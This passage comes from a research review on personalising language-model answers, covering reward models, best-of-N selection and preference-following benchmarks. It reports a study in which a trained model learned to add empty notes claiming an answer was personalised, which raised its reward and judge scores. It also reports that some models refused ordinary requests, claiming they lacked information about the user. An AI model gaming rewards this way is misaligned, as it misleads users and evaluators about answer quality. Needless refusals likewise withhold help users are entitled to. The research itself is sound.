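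Fragment scores are less arbitrary in practice than the theorem allows. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that ordinary reward models score fragments more accurately when the text is cut where the language model is uncertain about what comes next. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared the rewards for partial and complete responses to 50 prompts, using a single reward model. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. The scores are therefore least reliable at the start, where a choice between a gamified plan and an ordinary one may already determine the rest. The high correlations may partly reflect differences between prompts, whereas steering depends on ranking continuations of the same prompt correctly.

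Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on fragments as well, assuming that every beginning of a preferred response is better than the equally long beginning of the rejected one. With unlimited data, a fragment's score would reflect how often responses that begin with it are preferred. But a good opening gets a bad label if the response goes wrong later. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that a dataset usually has only one or a few continuations of any fragment, so the reward model may favour an opening whose best continuation is worse than another's. For example, one opening might lead to plans that the user would score 9, 2 and 2, and another to plans that would all score 5. The second opening has the higher average, but the first leads to the best plan.

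GenARM addresses the problem by learning a reward for each next token. Xu and colleagues proved that these rewards can represent any preference over complete responses, but choosing tokens one at a time can still give the wrong distribution. Suppose the base model and the reward model both give each of two openings a probability of 0.5. The continuations differ:

| Opening | Base model: badges | Base model: conversation | Reward model: badges | Reward model: conversation |
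|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At λ = 1, the intended distribution multiplies the two models' probabilities for each complete response and rescales the results to sum to one. Under this distribution, 10% of responses are badge plans, mainly because only 18% use the first opening. GenARM chooses the opening without looking ahead, so it uses each one half the time. After the first opening, the products for badges and conversation are both 0.09, so GenARM picks badges half the time. Overall, it writes a badge plan 26% of the time, which is better than the base model's 50% but well above the intended 10%.

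This may explain some of GenARM's remaining errors, but probably not its poor paper titles in Rezk and colleagues' study. GenARM's reward model scored nearly all the finished titles above the unsteered ones, so the steering found high-reward text, but the reward was apparently a poor predictor of what the researchers would write.

### Text that only looks personalised

A reward model may learn that personalised answers often mention the user, and then give high scores to mentions that don't improve the answer. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* when they trained language models with PPO and a Bradley–Terry reward model. Although they personalised the models through training, their reward model was of the same general type as those used in decoding-time personalisation.

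The language model learned to name the user's traits and to add a note saying that the answer had taken them into account. Zhu and colleagues report that such notes greatly increased the reward with little real improvement, and that they could also raise an LLM judge's score. In one example, the user asks for restaurants with a technological atmosphere and healthy food near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer uses the user's name, mentions their Tesla, and compares the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors. It ends with a note about having considered the user's profession, diet and hotel habits.

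A reward model could give a high score to a Spanish study plan that begins "Since you dislike gamified learning" but then awards a badge every Friday. A developer can test for this by adding that opening to a plan that ignores the preference and checking whether the reward rises.

Zhu and colleagues also trained with a reward model that writes a critique before scoring helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The resulting answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with 995 for the Bradley–Terry model. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o's answers was also higher, at 59.5% compared with 51.8%. It rose to 64.1% when the language model also revised its answers in response to the critiques during training. Yet the two types of reward model were about equally accurate on existing preference pairs, at 80.6% and 78.7% with 14 billion parameters and 77.5% and 77.6% with 7 billion. Those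 pairs contained few of the tricks that a language model learns during training, so accuracy on them barely reflected the difference between the reward models.

Decoding-time methods should be less prone to this. PPO can train a model to add a note to every answer, even if the base model almost never writes one. Best-of-N can select an answer with such a note only if one of the candidates contains it, and in reward-guided decoding the reward has to outweigh the note's low probability under the base model. However, when the prompt includes the user's profile, the base model may mention the user's traits often enough for selection to favour answers that do.

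### Failing for some users and some prompts

An average over many users can hide that a reward model works for some and fails for others. Zhang and He measured these failures under conditions that rule out several of the problems above. They used best-of-N, so the reward models didn't have to score fragments, and they trained the reward models on the same kind of candidates the models later ranked.

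A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote up to 30 candidates for each prompt, which included examples of the user's past writing. The tasks were news headlines, paper titles, abstracts, Reddit posts and product reviews. True quality meant the average of a candidate's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores against what the user wrote. Reward models with 1.5 billion parameters learned to predict this average, either from all users together or separately for each user.

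Zhang and He distinguish two failures:

- User-level collapse means that the correlation between reward and quality is below 0.1 for a user. The reward model often gives this user's candidates nearly identical scores.
- Query-level reward hacking means that the correlation is negative among the candidates for one prompt, so that higher rewards tend to go to worse text.

Both kinds of reward model collapsed for some users, and which did worse depended on the task. On product reviews, the per-user models collapsed for five of the 20 users tested (25%) and the global model for none. On headlines, the global model collapsed for 33% of users and the per-user models for 20%. Averaged over the five tasks, the rates were 11% for the global model and 15% for the per-user models. On most tasks, the per-user models collapsed more often for users whose candidates were all about equally good. If three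 candidates have qualities of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42, predicting 0.40 for all of them gives a mean squared error of only 0.0003. An error that small leaves little for training to correct, even though identical predictions are useless for choosing between the candidates.

On paper titles, 46% of prompts had a negative correlation under the global model and 37% under the per-user models. Calling this "hacking" is probably an overstatement, because a reward model that scored at random would have a negative correlation on about half of all prompts. The 46% mostly shows that the global model's scores contained very little information about which title was better. The evidence of harm is clearer on headlines. When the prompt contained both a description of the user and examples of their writing, a random candidate had an average ROUGE of 0.376, while the candidate the global model chose from 30 averaged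 0.316.

### How correlation determines the gain

Zhang and He extend their formula for the gain from best-of-N to cover both failures. They start with an ideal selector that always picks the best candidate. If quality has a standard deviation of σ and its distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the best of N candidates is on average at most σ · √(2 ln N) better than a typical one. This bound grows slowly with N because each additional candidate is less likely to beat the best so far.

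A real selector picks the candidate with the highest reward out of N, and that reward is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. If reward and quality have a correlation of ρ, a candidate one standard deviation above average in reward is about ρ standard deviations above average in quality. The expected gain in quality is therefore ρ times the gain from selecting by quality directly.

The last step averages over users and prompts. Let α be the share of users for whom the reward model collapses, and assume that they gain nothing. For everyone else, let β be the share of prompts with a negative correlation, averaging ρ₋, and let ρ₊ be the average on the remaining prompts:

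effective correlation = (1 − α) · [(1 − β) · ρ₊ − β · |ρ₋|]

gain ≈ effective correlation · σ · √(2 ln N)

For the per-user models on product reviews, α is 0.25, β is 0.19, ρ₊ is 0.32 and ρ₋ is −0.25. The bracket is about 0.21, and accounting for the users who gain nothing lowers the effective correlation to 0.16. The global model's effective correlation on the same task is 0.46, so personalising the reward model made it much worse at choosing on this task. The table also includes a third, probabilistic model that Zhang and He designed to reduce both failures.

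| Effective correlation | Global | Per-user | Probabilistic per-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Paper titles | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Reddit posts | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Product reviews | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

With 30 candidates and an assumed σ of 0.05 on ROUGE's scale from 0 to 1, the ideal gain is about 0.13. The average effective correlations correspond to gains of about 0.025 for the per-user models and 0.08 for the probabilistic ones. All three figures are somewhat too high, because the best of 30 draws from a normal distribution averages only 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. Using that value would lower them by about a fifth. Zhang and He avoid this problem in their own predictions by fitting the constant to the ideal selector's results on each task.

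The formula also assumes that the correlation is the same among good and bad candidates. Zhang and He acknowledge that the correlation is usually weaker among the best candidates, where the differences are subtle. Best-of-N depends mainly on the best candidates, so a reward model that is good at recognising bad text may help less than you would expect from its overall correlation.

### Predicting uncertainty as well as quality

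The probabilistic reward model predicts two numbers for each candidate, the expected quality μ and a variance v, which is large when the prediction is uncertain. For a candidate with true quality y, the main part of the training loss is:

loss = ½ · log v + (y − μ)² / (2v)

A large v reduces the penalty for a wrong μ, but the first term increases with v, which discourages the model from predicting high variance for every example. The variance also controls how strongly each example changes μ during training, because the gradient with respect to μ is (μ − y)/v. For an error of 0.1, the size of the gradient is 10 if v is 0.01 and 2.5 if v is 0.04. Examples that the model can't predict therefore have less influence, which should keep it from fitting accidental patterns. A second part of the loss trains the model to rank good candidates in the right order.

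At generation time the method ignores v and chooses the candidate with the highest μ. Zhang and He tried subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, much as Yu, Wu and Block do, but it never helped. On headlines, the strongest penalty lowered ROUGE from 0.179 to 0.169. Penalising uncertainty can therefore work in one setting and fail in another, depending on whether high uncertainty indicates an overrated response.

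With the probabilistic model, collapse disappeared on all five tasks, and the average share of prompts with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%. Zhang and He report that the model closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between a random choice and the ideal one. On product reviews, for example, a random choice scored 0.259, the model's choice 0.337 and the ideal choice 0.352, so the model gained 0.078 of a possible 0.093. The reported range matches the results for prompts that include a written description of the user. With only retrieved examples in the prompt, the model closed about 49% of the gap on headlines.

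An experiment on headlines supports the idea that the new loss is responsible. Ordinary squared-error training gave a ROUGE of 0.139, and adding the ranking loss to it didn't help. The probabilistic loss gave 0.156 alone and 0.179 with the ranking loss. In the main comparison, however, the probabilistic models also had different learning rates, smaller batches and more passes through the data than the ordinary per-user models, so some of the improvement there may come from these settings.

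The method also needs a lot of data. The tests covered the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each task. With a tenth of each user's training data, choosing from 30 candidate headlines gave a ROUGE score of 0.130, barely above the 0.128 of a random choice. With half the data, the score was 0.141. So someone with a dozen rated conversations would probably see no benefit.

### Is the reward model just learning ROUGE?

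These reward models are trained to predict ROUGE and then tested with ROUGE. The test isn't strictly circular, because the reward model is never given the user's text for a test prompt. But the whole analysis treats ROUGE as the user's preference. If a user would have preferred a differently worded headline, a reward model that correctly scored it higher would count as hacked.

Zhang and He checked their headline results with a version of BERTScore. The probabilistic model's choices scored 0.392, against 0.372 for random choices and 0.348 for the global model's. This makes it less likely that the probabilistic model's improvement, or the global model's harm, came only from ROUGE counting shared words. However, the ordinary per-user models scored 0.362, below random, although they had beaten random under ROUGE. Like ROUGE, BERTScore compares outputs with what users once wrote, so it can't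 show whether they would prefer something else.

Zhang and He also had a general-purpose language model rate headlines after reading the user's past ones. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with ROUGE, and choosing headlines by these ratings improved ROUGE little or not at all. They conclude that such a model can't recognise an individual's style from a limited history. But the results would look the same if the ratings reflected qualities that ROUGE doesn't measure, and we can't tell which explanation is right without the users' own judgements.

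## How can a stated preference be tested as behaviour?

Checking an answer against a stated preference doesn't require a reward model or a reference text, but the check is only informative if the model would otherwise have gone against the preference. For example, if someone who can't stand gamified learning asks for the Spanish word for "bread", every method passes because the model would have no reason to suggest a game anyway.

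### Turning a preference into a test

A tester states or implies a preference, then later asks a question whose obvious answer would violate it. The tester decides in advance what counts as following the preference.

The user in this example could open the conversation with "I dislike gamified learning." Alternatively, the assistant could offer a flashcard app with points, an evening class and a podcast, and the user could imply the preference by replying that the app isn't for them but the other two sound fine. After they discuss other things, the user asks, "What's a fun way to learn Spanish at home?" The user doesn't mention the preference here, and the model might respond to the word "fun" by suggesting something with badges and streaks.

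The tester writes down the criteria before generating any answers, because a tester who decides after reading the outputs can choose criteria that favour their own method. If the user dislikes gamification, for example, an answer violates the preference if it recommends points, badges, levels, leaderboards or streaks. An unscored weekly quiz is not a violation, and neither is advice to avoid apps with badges. The answer must also suggest something usable, because otherwise a refusal would pass.

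The tester should also ask the question without the preference. Suppose 90 of 100 answers then contain game elements, compared with 30 when the preference is in the prompt and 20 when steering is added. The prompt prevented 60 violations and steering prevented another 10. But if only 15 answers contained game elements without the preference, a method that does nothing would score 85%.

### How PrefEval works

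Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built a large test of this kind called PrefEval. It has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 everyday topics, such as restaurants, fitness and learning styles. In one example, a user who doesn't like jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote the pairs with help from GPT-4 and two Claude models and checked them by hand.

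Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 pairs in total:

- Explicit: the user states the preference in one sentence.
- Choice-based: the user accepts or rejects options that the assistant offers, over two turns.
- Persona-driven: a conversation of four to eight turns is mostly about something else, and one sentence reveals the preference.

Between the preference and the question, Zhao, Hong and colleagues insert unrelated conversations between real people and chatbots, up to about 100,000 tokens.

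In the generation task, the model writes an answer and an LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, checks whether the answer violates the preference, acknowledges a preference, invents one the user doesn't have, and is helpful. The combination of results determines the type of error. The answers below are made up for the Spanish example.

| Answer | Violates? | Acknowledges? | Invents? | Helps? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
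| "Try an app with badges and streaks." | Yes | No | – | Yes | Preference-unaware violation |
| "Since you love competition, join a leaderboard." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preference hallucination violation |
| "Since you dislike gamified learning, study from a book and earn a badge every Friday." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Inconsistency violation |
| "I can't recommend anything without knowing your preferences." | No | No | – | No | Unhelpful response |
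| "Meet a conversation partner on Tuesdays and watch a Spanish film on Fridays." | No | No | – | Yes | Correct |

The last answer passes without mentioning the preference, which is reasonable because the user wanted a way to learn Spanish, not an acknowledgement of the preference. The published rules have no category for an answer that both violates the preference and is unhelpful, but such an answer should also count as an error.

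In the classification task, the model sees four options and picks one. Only one of them follows the preference.

### What happens in longer conversations

The table shows Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on explicit preferences. The reminder is a sentence before the answer that tells the model to consider the user's stated preference.

| Tokens in the prompt | Written answer | Written, with reminder | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, with reminder |
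|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 99% | 80% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 13% | 99% | 74% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 8% | 87% | 58% | 88% |
| 103,000 | 8% | 55% | 49% | 74% |

Without a reminder, the accuracy of written answers falls sharply after about five unrelated turns. A reminder that doesn't repeat the preference restores accuracy to 99%, so the model still has access to the preference at that point. The reminder becomes less effective in very long conversations, where retrieving the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question worked best for most of the models.

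According to the paper's abstract, accuracy is below 10% after ten turns for most models. In the detailed results, most scores for implicit preferences are below 10%, with a range of 6% to 11%, but the six models score 10% to 17% on explicit preferences.

Prompting also changed the kinds of error. It reduced preference-unaware violations, but led to more answers that acknowledged the preference and violated it anyway, or that invented a preference. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. Two methods with the same accuracy can therefore fail in very different ways, which is a reason to report the error types separately.

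These scores date from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Within the paper, later models already did much better than older ones on short conversations. On restaurant questions after ten turns, OpenAI's o3 scored 71% without a reminder and 100% with one, compared with 7% and 98% for the older GPT-4o. But after 300 turns, o3 scored only 5% and 43%.

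### Decoding-time methods on PrefEval

Zhao, Hong and colleagues tested prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran decoding-time methods on PrefEval to test REAR, which scores a response by how much more likely the preference makes it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and included no unrelated turns in the conversations.

| Method | Explicit, written | "Implicit choice", multiple choice | Implicit, written |
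|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 67.0% | 71.5% | 12.0% |
| Linear Alignment | 64.2% | 78.0% | 12.8% |
| Amulet | 68.5% | 70.4% | 13.1% |
| Best-of-16, generative reward | 69.0% | 74.7% | 12.9% |
| Best-of-16, REAR | 74.1% | 78.2% | 16.2% |
| Tree search, REAR | 77.7% | 78.6% | 19.1% |

Linear Alignment, like Amulet, changes the next-token probabilities. The generative reward comes from asking the base model whether each of its own answers is good and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

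REAR's improvement on explicit preferences is too large to be chance. If the subset has its full 1,000 questions, a score near 67% has a margin of error of about three points, so Amulet's gain of 1.5 points and the generative reward's gain of 2.0 could easily be noise. REAR and the generative reward each pick the best of 16 candidates, so REAR's five-point lead must come from choosing better.

On implicit preferences, even the best method fails four times out of five. If the model doesn't use the one sentence that reveals the preference, REAR probably has little to amplify. Long conversations cause a similar problem. With five unrelated turns before an explicit question, REAR with tree search raised accuracy from 13.3% to 33.4%, but with 100 turns, it raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 7.2%. Amulet and Linear Alignment ran out of memory on the longer inputs.

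The comparison lacks the most important baseline, a reminder. In the original PrefEval tests, a reminder raised the six models' scores from 62–80% to 95–99% on explicit preferences in the shortest conversations. Those scores aren't directly comparable with REAR's 77.7% because the models and judges were different. But a reminder takes only one sentence, while REAR needs 16 candidates or an equivalent search, so a developer should try the reminder first and then test whether adding REAR improves the results.

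Zhang and colleagues also used Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a general reward model, to choose among 16 candidates. Choosing with REAR gave better results on three of four benchmark tasks, and REAR with tree search did better on all four. REAR needs no preference data, so this result is useful to anyone who has none.

REAR's weight λ affected accuracy more on multiple choice than on explicit preferences. For λ between 3 and 50, tree search scored between 75.1% and 77.4% on explicit preferences, always well above greedy decoding. On multiple choice it scored between 73.8% and 78.6%, and at λ = 3 it scored below both Linear Alignment and the generative reward. The headline results use λ = 20 except in two cases, where other values had scored higher. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose λ on a fifth of the questions and tested on the rest, no PrefEval score was more than 0.2 points lower than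 with the headline value, so tuning on the test questions doesn't explain the gains. With λ = 20 on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, tree search raised explicit accuracy from 74.6% to 86.4%.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a PrefEval test of UPSHIFT, an activation-steering method, on Qwen3-8B. Without steering, the model scored 68.8% on written answers and 78.4% on multiple choice. Adding a direction taken from the conversation raised these scores to 76.4% and 83.6%, and stronger steering did slightly worse. PrefEval has no repeated requests for revision, which UPSHIFT normally learns from, so this result doesn't show that the method can infer a preference from feedback. The test also had no reminder baseline.

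### Why multiple choice can mislead

The table for Claude 3 Sonnet gives multiple-choice and written scores for the same preferences. At 3,000 tokens, the model picked the right option 74% of the time but wrote an acceptable answer only 13% of the time. It can therefore choose correctly on the multiple-choice test and still violate the preference, for example by recommending badges, when the user asks an open question.

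One reason is that the options give clues to the preference. If three of them involve points or badges and the fourth is a conversation partner, the contrast gives the model a cue to look for a preference about games. The model might even correctly choose the odd one out without having seen the preference. At 103,000 tokens, Claude 3 Sonnet's written answers were nearly always wrong, but it still scored 49% on the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would give 25%. Running those questions with the preference removed would show how much of the 49% comes from the options.

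Zhao, Hong and colleagues recommend multiple choice as a substitute that takes little compute, because its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those for written answers across models, prompting methods and conversation lengths. That correlation reflects large differences, such as whether the prompt included a reminder. It doesn't show that multiple choice can correctly rank steering methods whose scores are a few points apart, and the REAR results suggest that it can't. Linear Alignment was almost level with REAR on multiple choice but scored below greedy decoding on written answers. Those two subsets also express preferences differently, so the answer format may not be the only reason for the discrepancy.

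It's also easy to confuse the formats when comparing papers. *PREF* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate personalised text without a reference, reports 92% to 97% accuracy on PrefEval's implicit multiple-choice questions, compared with 84% to 91% for a reminder. But its baseline scores for all three models, with and without a reminder, are identical to PrefEval's scores for written answers to choice-based preferences. The comparison is therefore probably between multiple-choice accuracy and scores on the harder task of writing an answer.

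### Checking violations with rules

The remaining tests in this section come from studies of memory and prompting systems, not decoding-time steering. Their scores don't measure how well steering works, but a developer could apply the same tests to a steered model.

A fixed rule can replace the LLM judge if a program can measure what the preference is about. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) gave six simulated users preferences about length, bullet points and language (English or Chinese). The users stated these preferences in one session. In the next, they set simple tasks, such as listing three healthy breakfasts, without repeating their preferences, and a program labelled violations as "too long", "no bullets" or "wrong language".

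Without memory, 42% of answers were too long and 50% lacked the bullets the user wanted. With VARS, a system that retrieves stored preferences and adds them to the prompt, the rates were 17% and 0%. The paper doesn't report how often answers were in the wrong language. All the rates are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the test covered very few answers.

A rule gives the same result every time, and an opening like "Since you prefer short answers" doesn't affect it. Rules work less well for preferences about meaning. A search for "badge" would flag "this plan has no badges" and miss "give yourself a gold star after each lesson". Even a formatting rule needs exceptions. Another task was "What is the capital of France?", which doesn't call for a bulleted list.

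In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues measured how much simulated users typed while working with the assistant on mathematics and coding problems. Users typed 194 tokens per session with VARS and 233 without memory, and completed about the same share of tasks in both cases. They typed least, 188 tokens, with a simpler retrieval system, but 44% of its sessions ran out of turns, compared with 26% for VARS. Users may make fewer corrections because they are satisfied or because they have given up, so this measure should be reported with a success rate.

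### Knowing a preference without acting on it

When an answer violates a preference, the model may have lost the preference or may have failed to use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, separate these by testing each preference twice. For a user with a pollen allergy, the "Know" test asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. The two tests run in separate sessions, so the first can't remind the model of the allergy before the second. The utilisation rate combines them:

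utilisation rate = preferences that pass both tests / preferences that pass the Know test

Feng, Ma and Chersoni tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences from 50 synthetic people. Some systems kept the whole history in the prompt, and others stored and retrieved parts of it. When users stated their preferences explicitly, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9% of those. The systems were least likely to act on the preferences they recalled about health, where a mistake could do the most harm.

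They then looked for the cause in 722 cases where Mem0, a memory system built on GPT-4o-mini, passed the Know test but failed the Act test. Adding the original conversation to the prompt fixed 31% of the cases. Another 53% passed only when the prompt stated the preference outright, and 16% failed even then. Some cases might have passed on a second attempt with the same prompt, so the first two shares could be slightly too high.

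Steering is mainly useful for the last 16% of cases, where the model ignores a clearly stated preference. In most of the other cases, a plain sentence in the prompt was enough. A developer whose steered model violates a preference should therefore run a Know test, then try stating the preference directly, before increasing λ.

The Act test is more lenient than PrefEval's. An answer passes if a judge finds that it takes more account of the preference than one the same model wrote without memory. A picnic plan that includes antihistamines but still recommends a flower meadow could pass, although PrefEval's judge might call it an inconsistency violation.

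### Preferences applied where they don't belong

In PrefEval, the preference should affect the answer to every question. A method that forced the preference into every response could therefore get a perfect score. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* and offer RPEval, a benchmark that includes irrelevant preferences. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

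For each question, the model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, include it among other suggestions, or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, human annotators were correct 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was correct 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompt included an instruction to judge whether the preference applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences, annotators ignored all of them in 75% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but with a single preference, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst.

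These figures come from a classification task, so they have the same weakness as multiple-choice tests. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested written text instead. It gave ten models a user's stored preferences and asked them to write formal messages, such as a loan application. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. Bold text might be suitable, but jokes, emojis or the nickname "Rambo" would not.

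| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% |

All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain their mistakes. Judged on the first column alone, the top three models would look equally good. Mistral 7B would look best on the second column alone, but only because it applied fewer preferences of either kind.

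Telling Gemini 3 Pro to apply only suitable preferences cut its use of unsuitable ones from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable ones fell by only four percentage points. But when Feng, Gan and colleagues tried such an instruction on failures from a commercial assistant, the average severity of the errors rose from 1.9 to 3.3 on a five-point scale.

An assistant can also bring up a relevant preference too often. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of whether an assistant keeps returning to the same preference or reveals private information in the wrong setting.

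Steering at a fixed strength could make over-application worse. UPSHIFT, for example, adds the same direction whether or not the preference is relevant. The PrefEval results for REAR and UPSHIFT can't show over-application, so each preference also needs a test question where it shouldn't apply. The user who dislikes gamified learning might ask for help with a treasure hunt for a child's birthday. Steering fails this test if it removes the points and prizes, even if it scores perfectly on Spanish study plans.

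### Are invented preferences like real ones?

These benchmarks all rely largely on invented users or preferences, so the tester knows the right answer, but the preferences are unusually clear. Yoon and colleagues kept only cases where annotators could clearly tell whether a preference applied. Feng, Ma and Chersoni linked each preference to a single passage of conversation, and expect the gap between recognising a preference and acting on it to be wider with real histories, which are messier and sometimes contradictory.

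When Zhao, Hong and colleagues added more preferences to a conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the original one more often, even when an added preference contradicted it. They suggest that repeated mentions draw the model's attention to preferences in general. In real conversations, someone who often talks about their tastes might therefore get better results than PrefEval predicts.

PrefEval's scores also don't measure how often a user would see a violation, because its questions are chosen to provoke one. If one question in fifty touches on a user's preference, a model that fails 30% of those questions violates the preference about once in every 170 questions overall. That rate may be tolerable for a dislike of badges but not for a food allergy.

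What people say they want may not match how they react to text, as the PRISM ratings suggested. Someone who says they dislike gamified learning might still enjoy keeping a streak, but PrefEval would count an answer that suggested keeping one as an error. These tests measure whether a model does what the user said, so finding out whether the user likes the result requires asking them.

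## How far can text overlap, model judges and human raters be trusted?

Few studies ask users whether they like the responses written for them. Most compare the responses with something the user wrote, or have a language model or an outside rater guess what the user would think of them. Researchers have checked some of these substitutes much more carefully than others.

### When overlap ranks responses wrongly

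Anyone who ranks responses by ROUGE or BERTScore assumes that a response is better the closer it is to the reference text. Suppose a friend asks the user who can't stand gamified learning for advice on Spanish, and the user writes, "Skip the badges and practise with a partner every week." An assistant drafts two replies in the user's name. The table shows their scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Draft | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
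|---|---|---|
| "Collect the badges and practise with a partner every week." | 90 | 90 |
| "Find a friend who speaks Spanish and chat on Tuesdays." | 20 | 10 |

The first draft shares nine of its ten words with the reference but recommends the badges. The user would agree with the second draft's advice, but it shares only "a" and "and" with the reference, in a different order. BERTScore would probably also wrongly score the first draft higher, because it differs from the reference by only one word.

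Overlap with a user's own writing can also mislead, even when it measures similarity perfectly. People often ask for help with writing because they don't like how they write. Someone whose complaints are usually rude may want a polite one, but a rude draft would score higher because it is closer to what they wrote themselves.

Text overlap is most useful when the task is to write as the user would and the differences in score are large. On Pref-LaMP, one reward model lowered ROUGE-1 by more than eight points, which suggests that it made the titles worse regardless of the researchers' tastes. A half-point difference is very little evidence of anyone's preferences.

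Adding a second overlap measure is of limited help because both measures depend on the same reference text. They also agree only moderately. Zhang and He compared ROUGE with a simplified BERTScore that represents each whole text as one list of numbers. The Pearson correlation was 0.66 for paper titles, 0.64 for headlines, 0.57 for abstracts, 0.45 for product reviews and 0.42 for Reddit posts. On Reddit posts, one score therefore accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other.

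These correlations pool all users and prompts, so they may partly reflect that some prompts are easier than others. Zhang and He don't report the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which is what matters for choosing between those responses.

### Can a language model guess what a user prefers?

An LLM judge doesn't need a reference text, but it must predict a person's taste from limited information. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested such predictions against people's own answers. They gave a language model a description of a person and two responses, and asked which response the person would choose. They also asked the model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted ratings of at least 80 as certain. The table shows the results for GPT-4. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

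| Data | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when certain | Share of cases rated certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts that reveal personal traits | 95% | 94% | 46% |
| PRISM ratings of chatbot replies | 73% | 90% | 12% |
| Answers to opinion surveys | 64% | 80% | 16% |
| Reactions to news articles | 59% | 100% (four cases) | 1% |

The Reddit task is easy because one response states something that matches the description and the other doesn't. Dong and colleagues compare the task to following instructions and don't consider it real personalisation. The descriptions in the other tasks often contain nothing relevant. For example, it's hard to tell from someone's profession what they like to drink.

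Keeping only the verdicts a model judge is certain about helps, but it leaves most cases unjudged, and the cases it keeps may be the wrong ones for testing personalisation. When Dong and colleagues removed everything from the PRISM descriptions except the person's religion, GPT-4 was still certain about 92 cases, down from 120, and right in 88% of them. It can't have learned much about people's taste in chatbot replies from their religion. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two PRISM replies is often clearly better regardless of who is reading. A judge's accuracy on those cases may not carry over to cases where users disagree.

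These results are for 2024 models. Stronger models may make better use of the same description, but they can't recover information that isn't in it, so better models alone won't solve the problem.

Zhang and He tested whether newer judges could recognise an individual's writing. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a description of the user and had it compare candidate headlines in a knockout tournament. It picked the headline with the higher ROUGE score 49.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. However, this measures the judge's agreement with ROUGE, not how often it would have agreed with the user.

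Another of Zhang and He's tests avoids this problem. A larger model, acting as judge, read a user's past headlines and then rated 30 candidates, including the one the user had really written. The real headline ranked 12.7th on average, compared with 15.5th for a random order, and was in the top five 35% of the time, about twice the 17% expected by chance. This suggests that the judge had a weak ability to pick out the real headline, although it may have been responding to good journalism rather than the user's style.

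### Agreement with outside annotators

More recent papers usually validate their judges against annotators who aren't the users, and report much better figures. Many of them use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges pick at random, each choosing the first response 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs, and κ will be zero. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

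Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (September 2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, reported that their model judge agreed with the majority of annotators 90% of the time, with a κ of 0.80. The annotators, nine computer science graduate students, made 419 judgements about which of two answers was more personalised and useful for someone with a given profile. The profiles summarised strangers' posts on the social network Bluesky, and the questions came from a separate dataset, so no user could confirm the students' choices or the judge's.

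A model judge can do as well as outside annotators and still be wrong about the user more than a third of the time. Dong and colleagues had crowd workers predict survey answers for 300 pairs of a person and a question, using the same descriptions that GPT-4 received. The majority answer from three workers was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. On cases rated certain, GPT-4 scored 79% and the workers 71%, but with fewer than 50 cases each, this difference could easily be chance.

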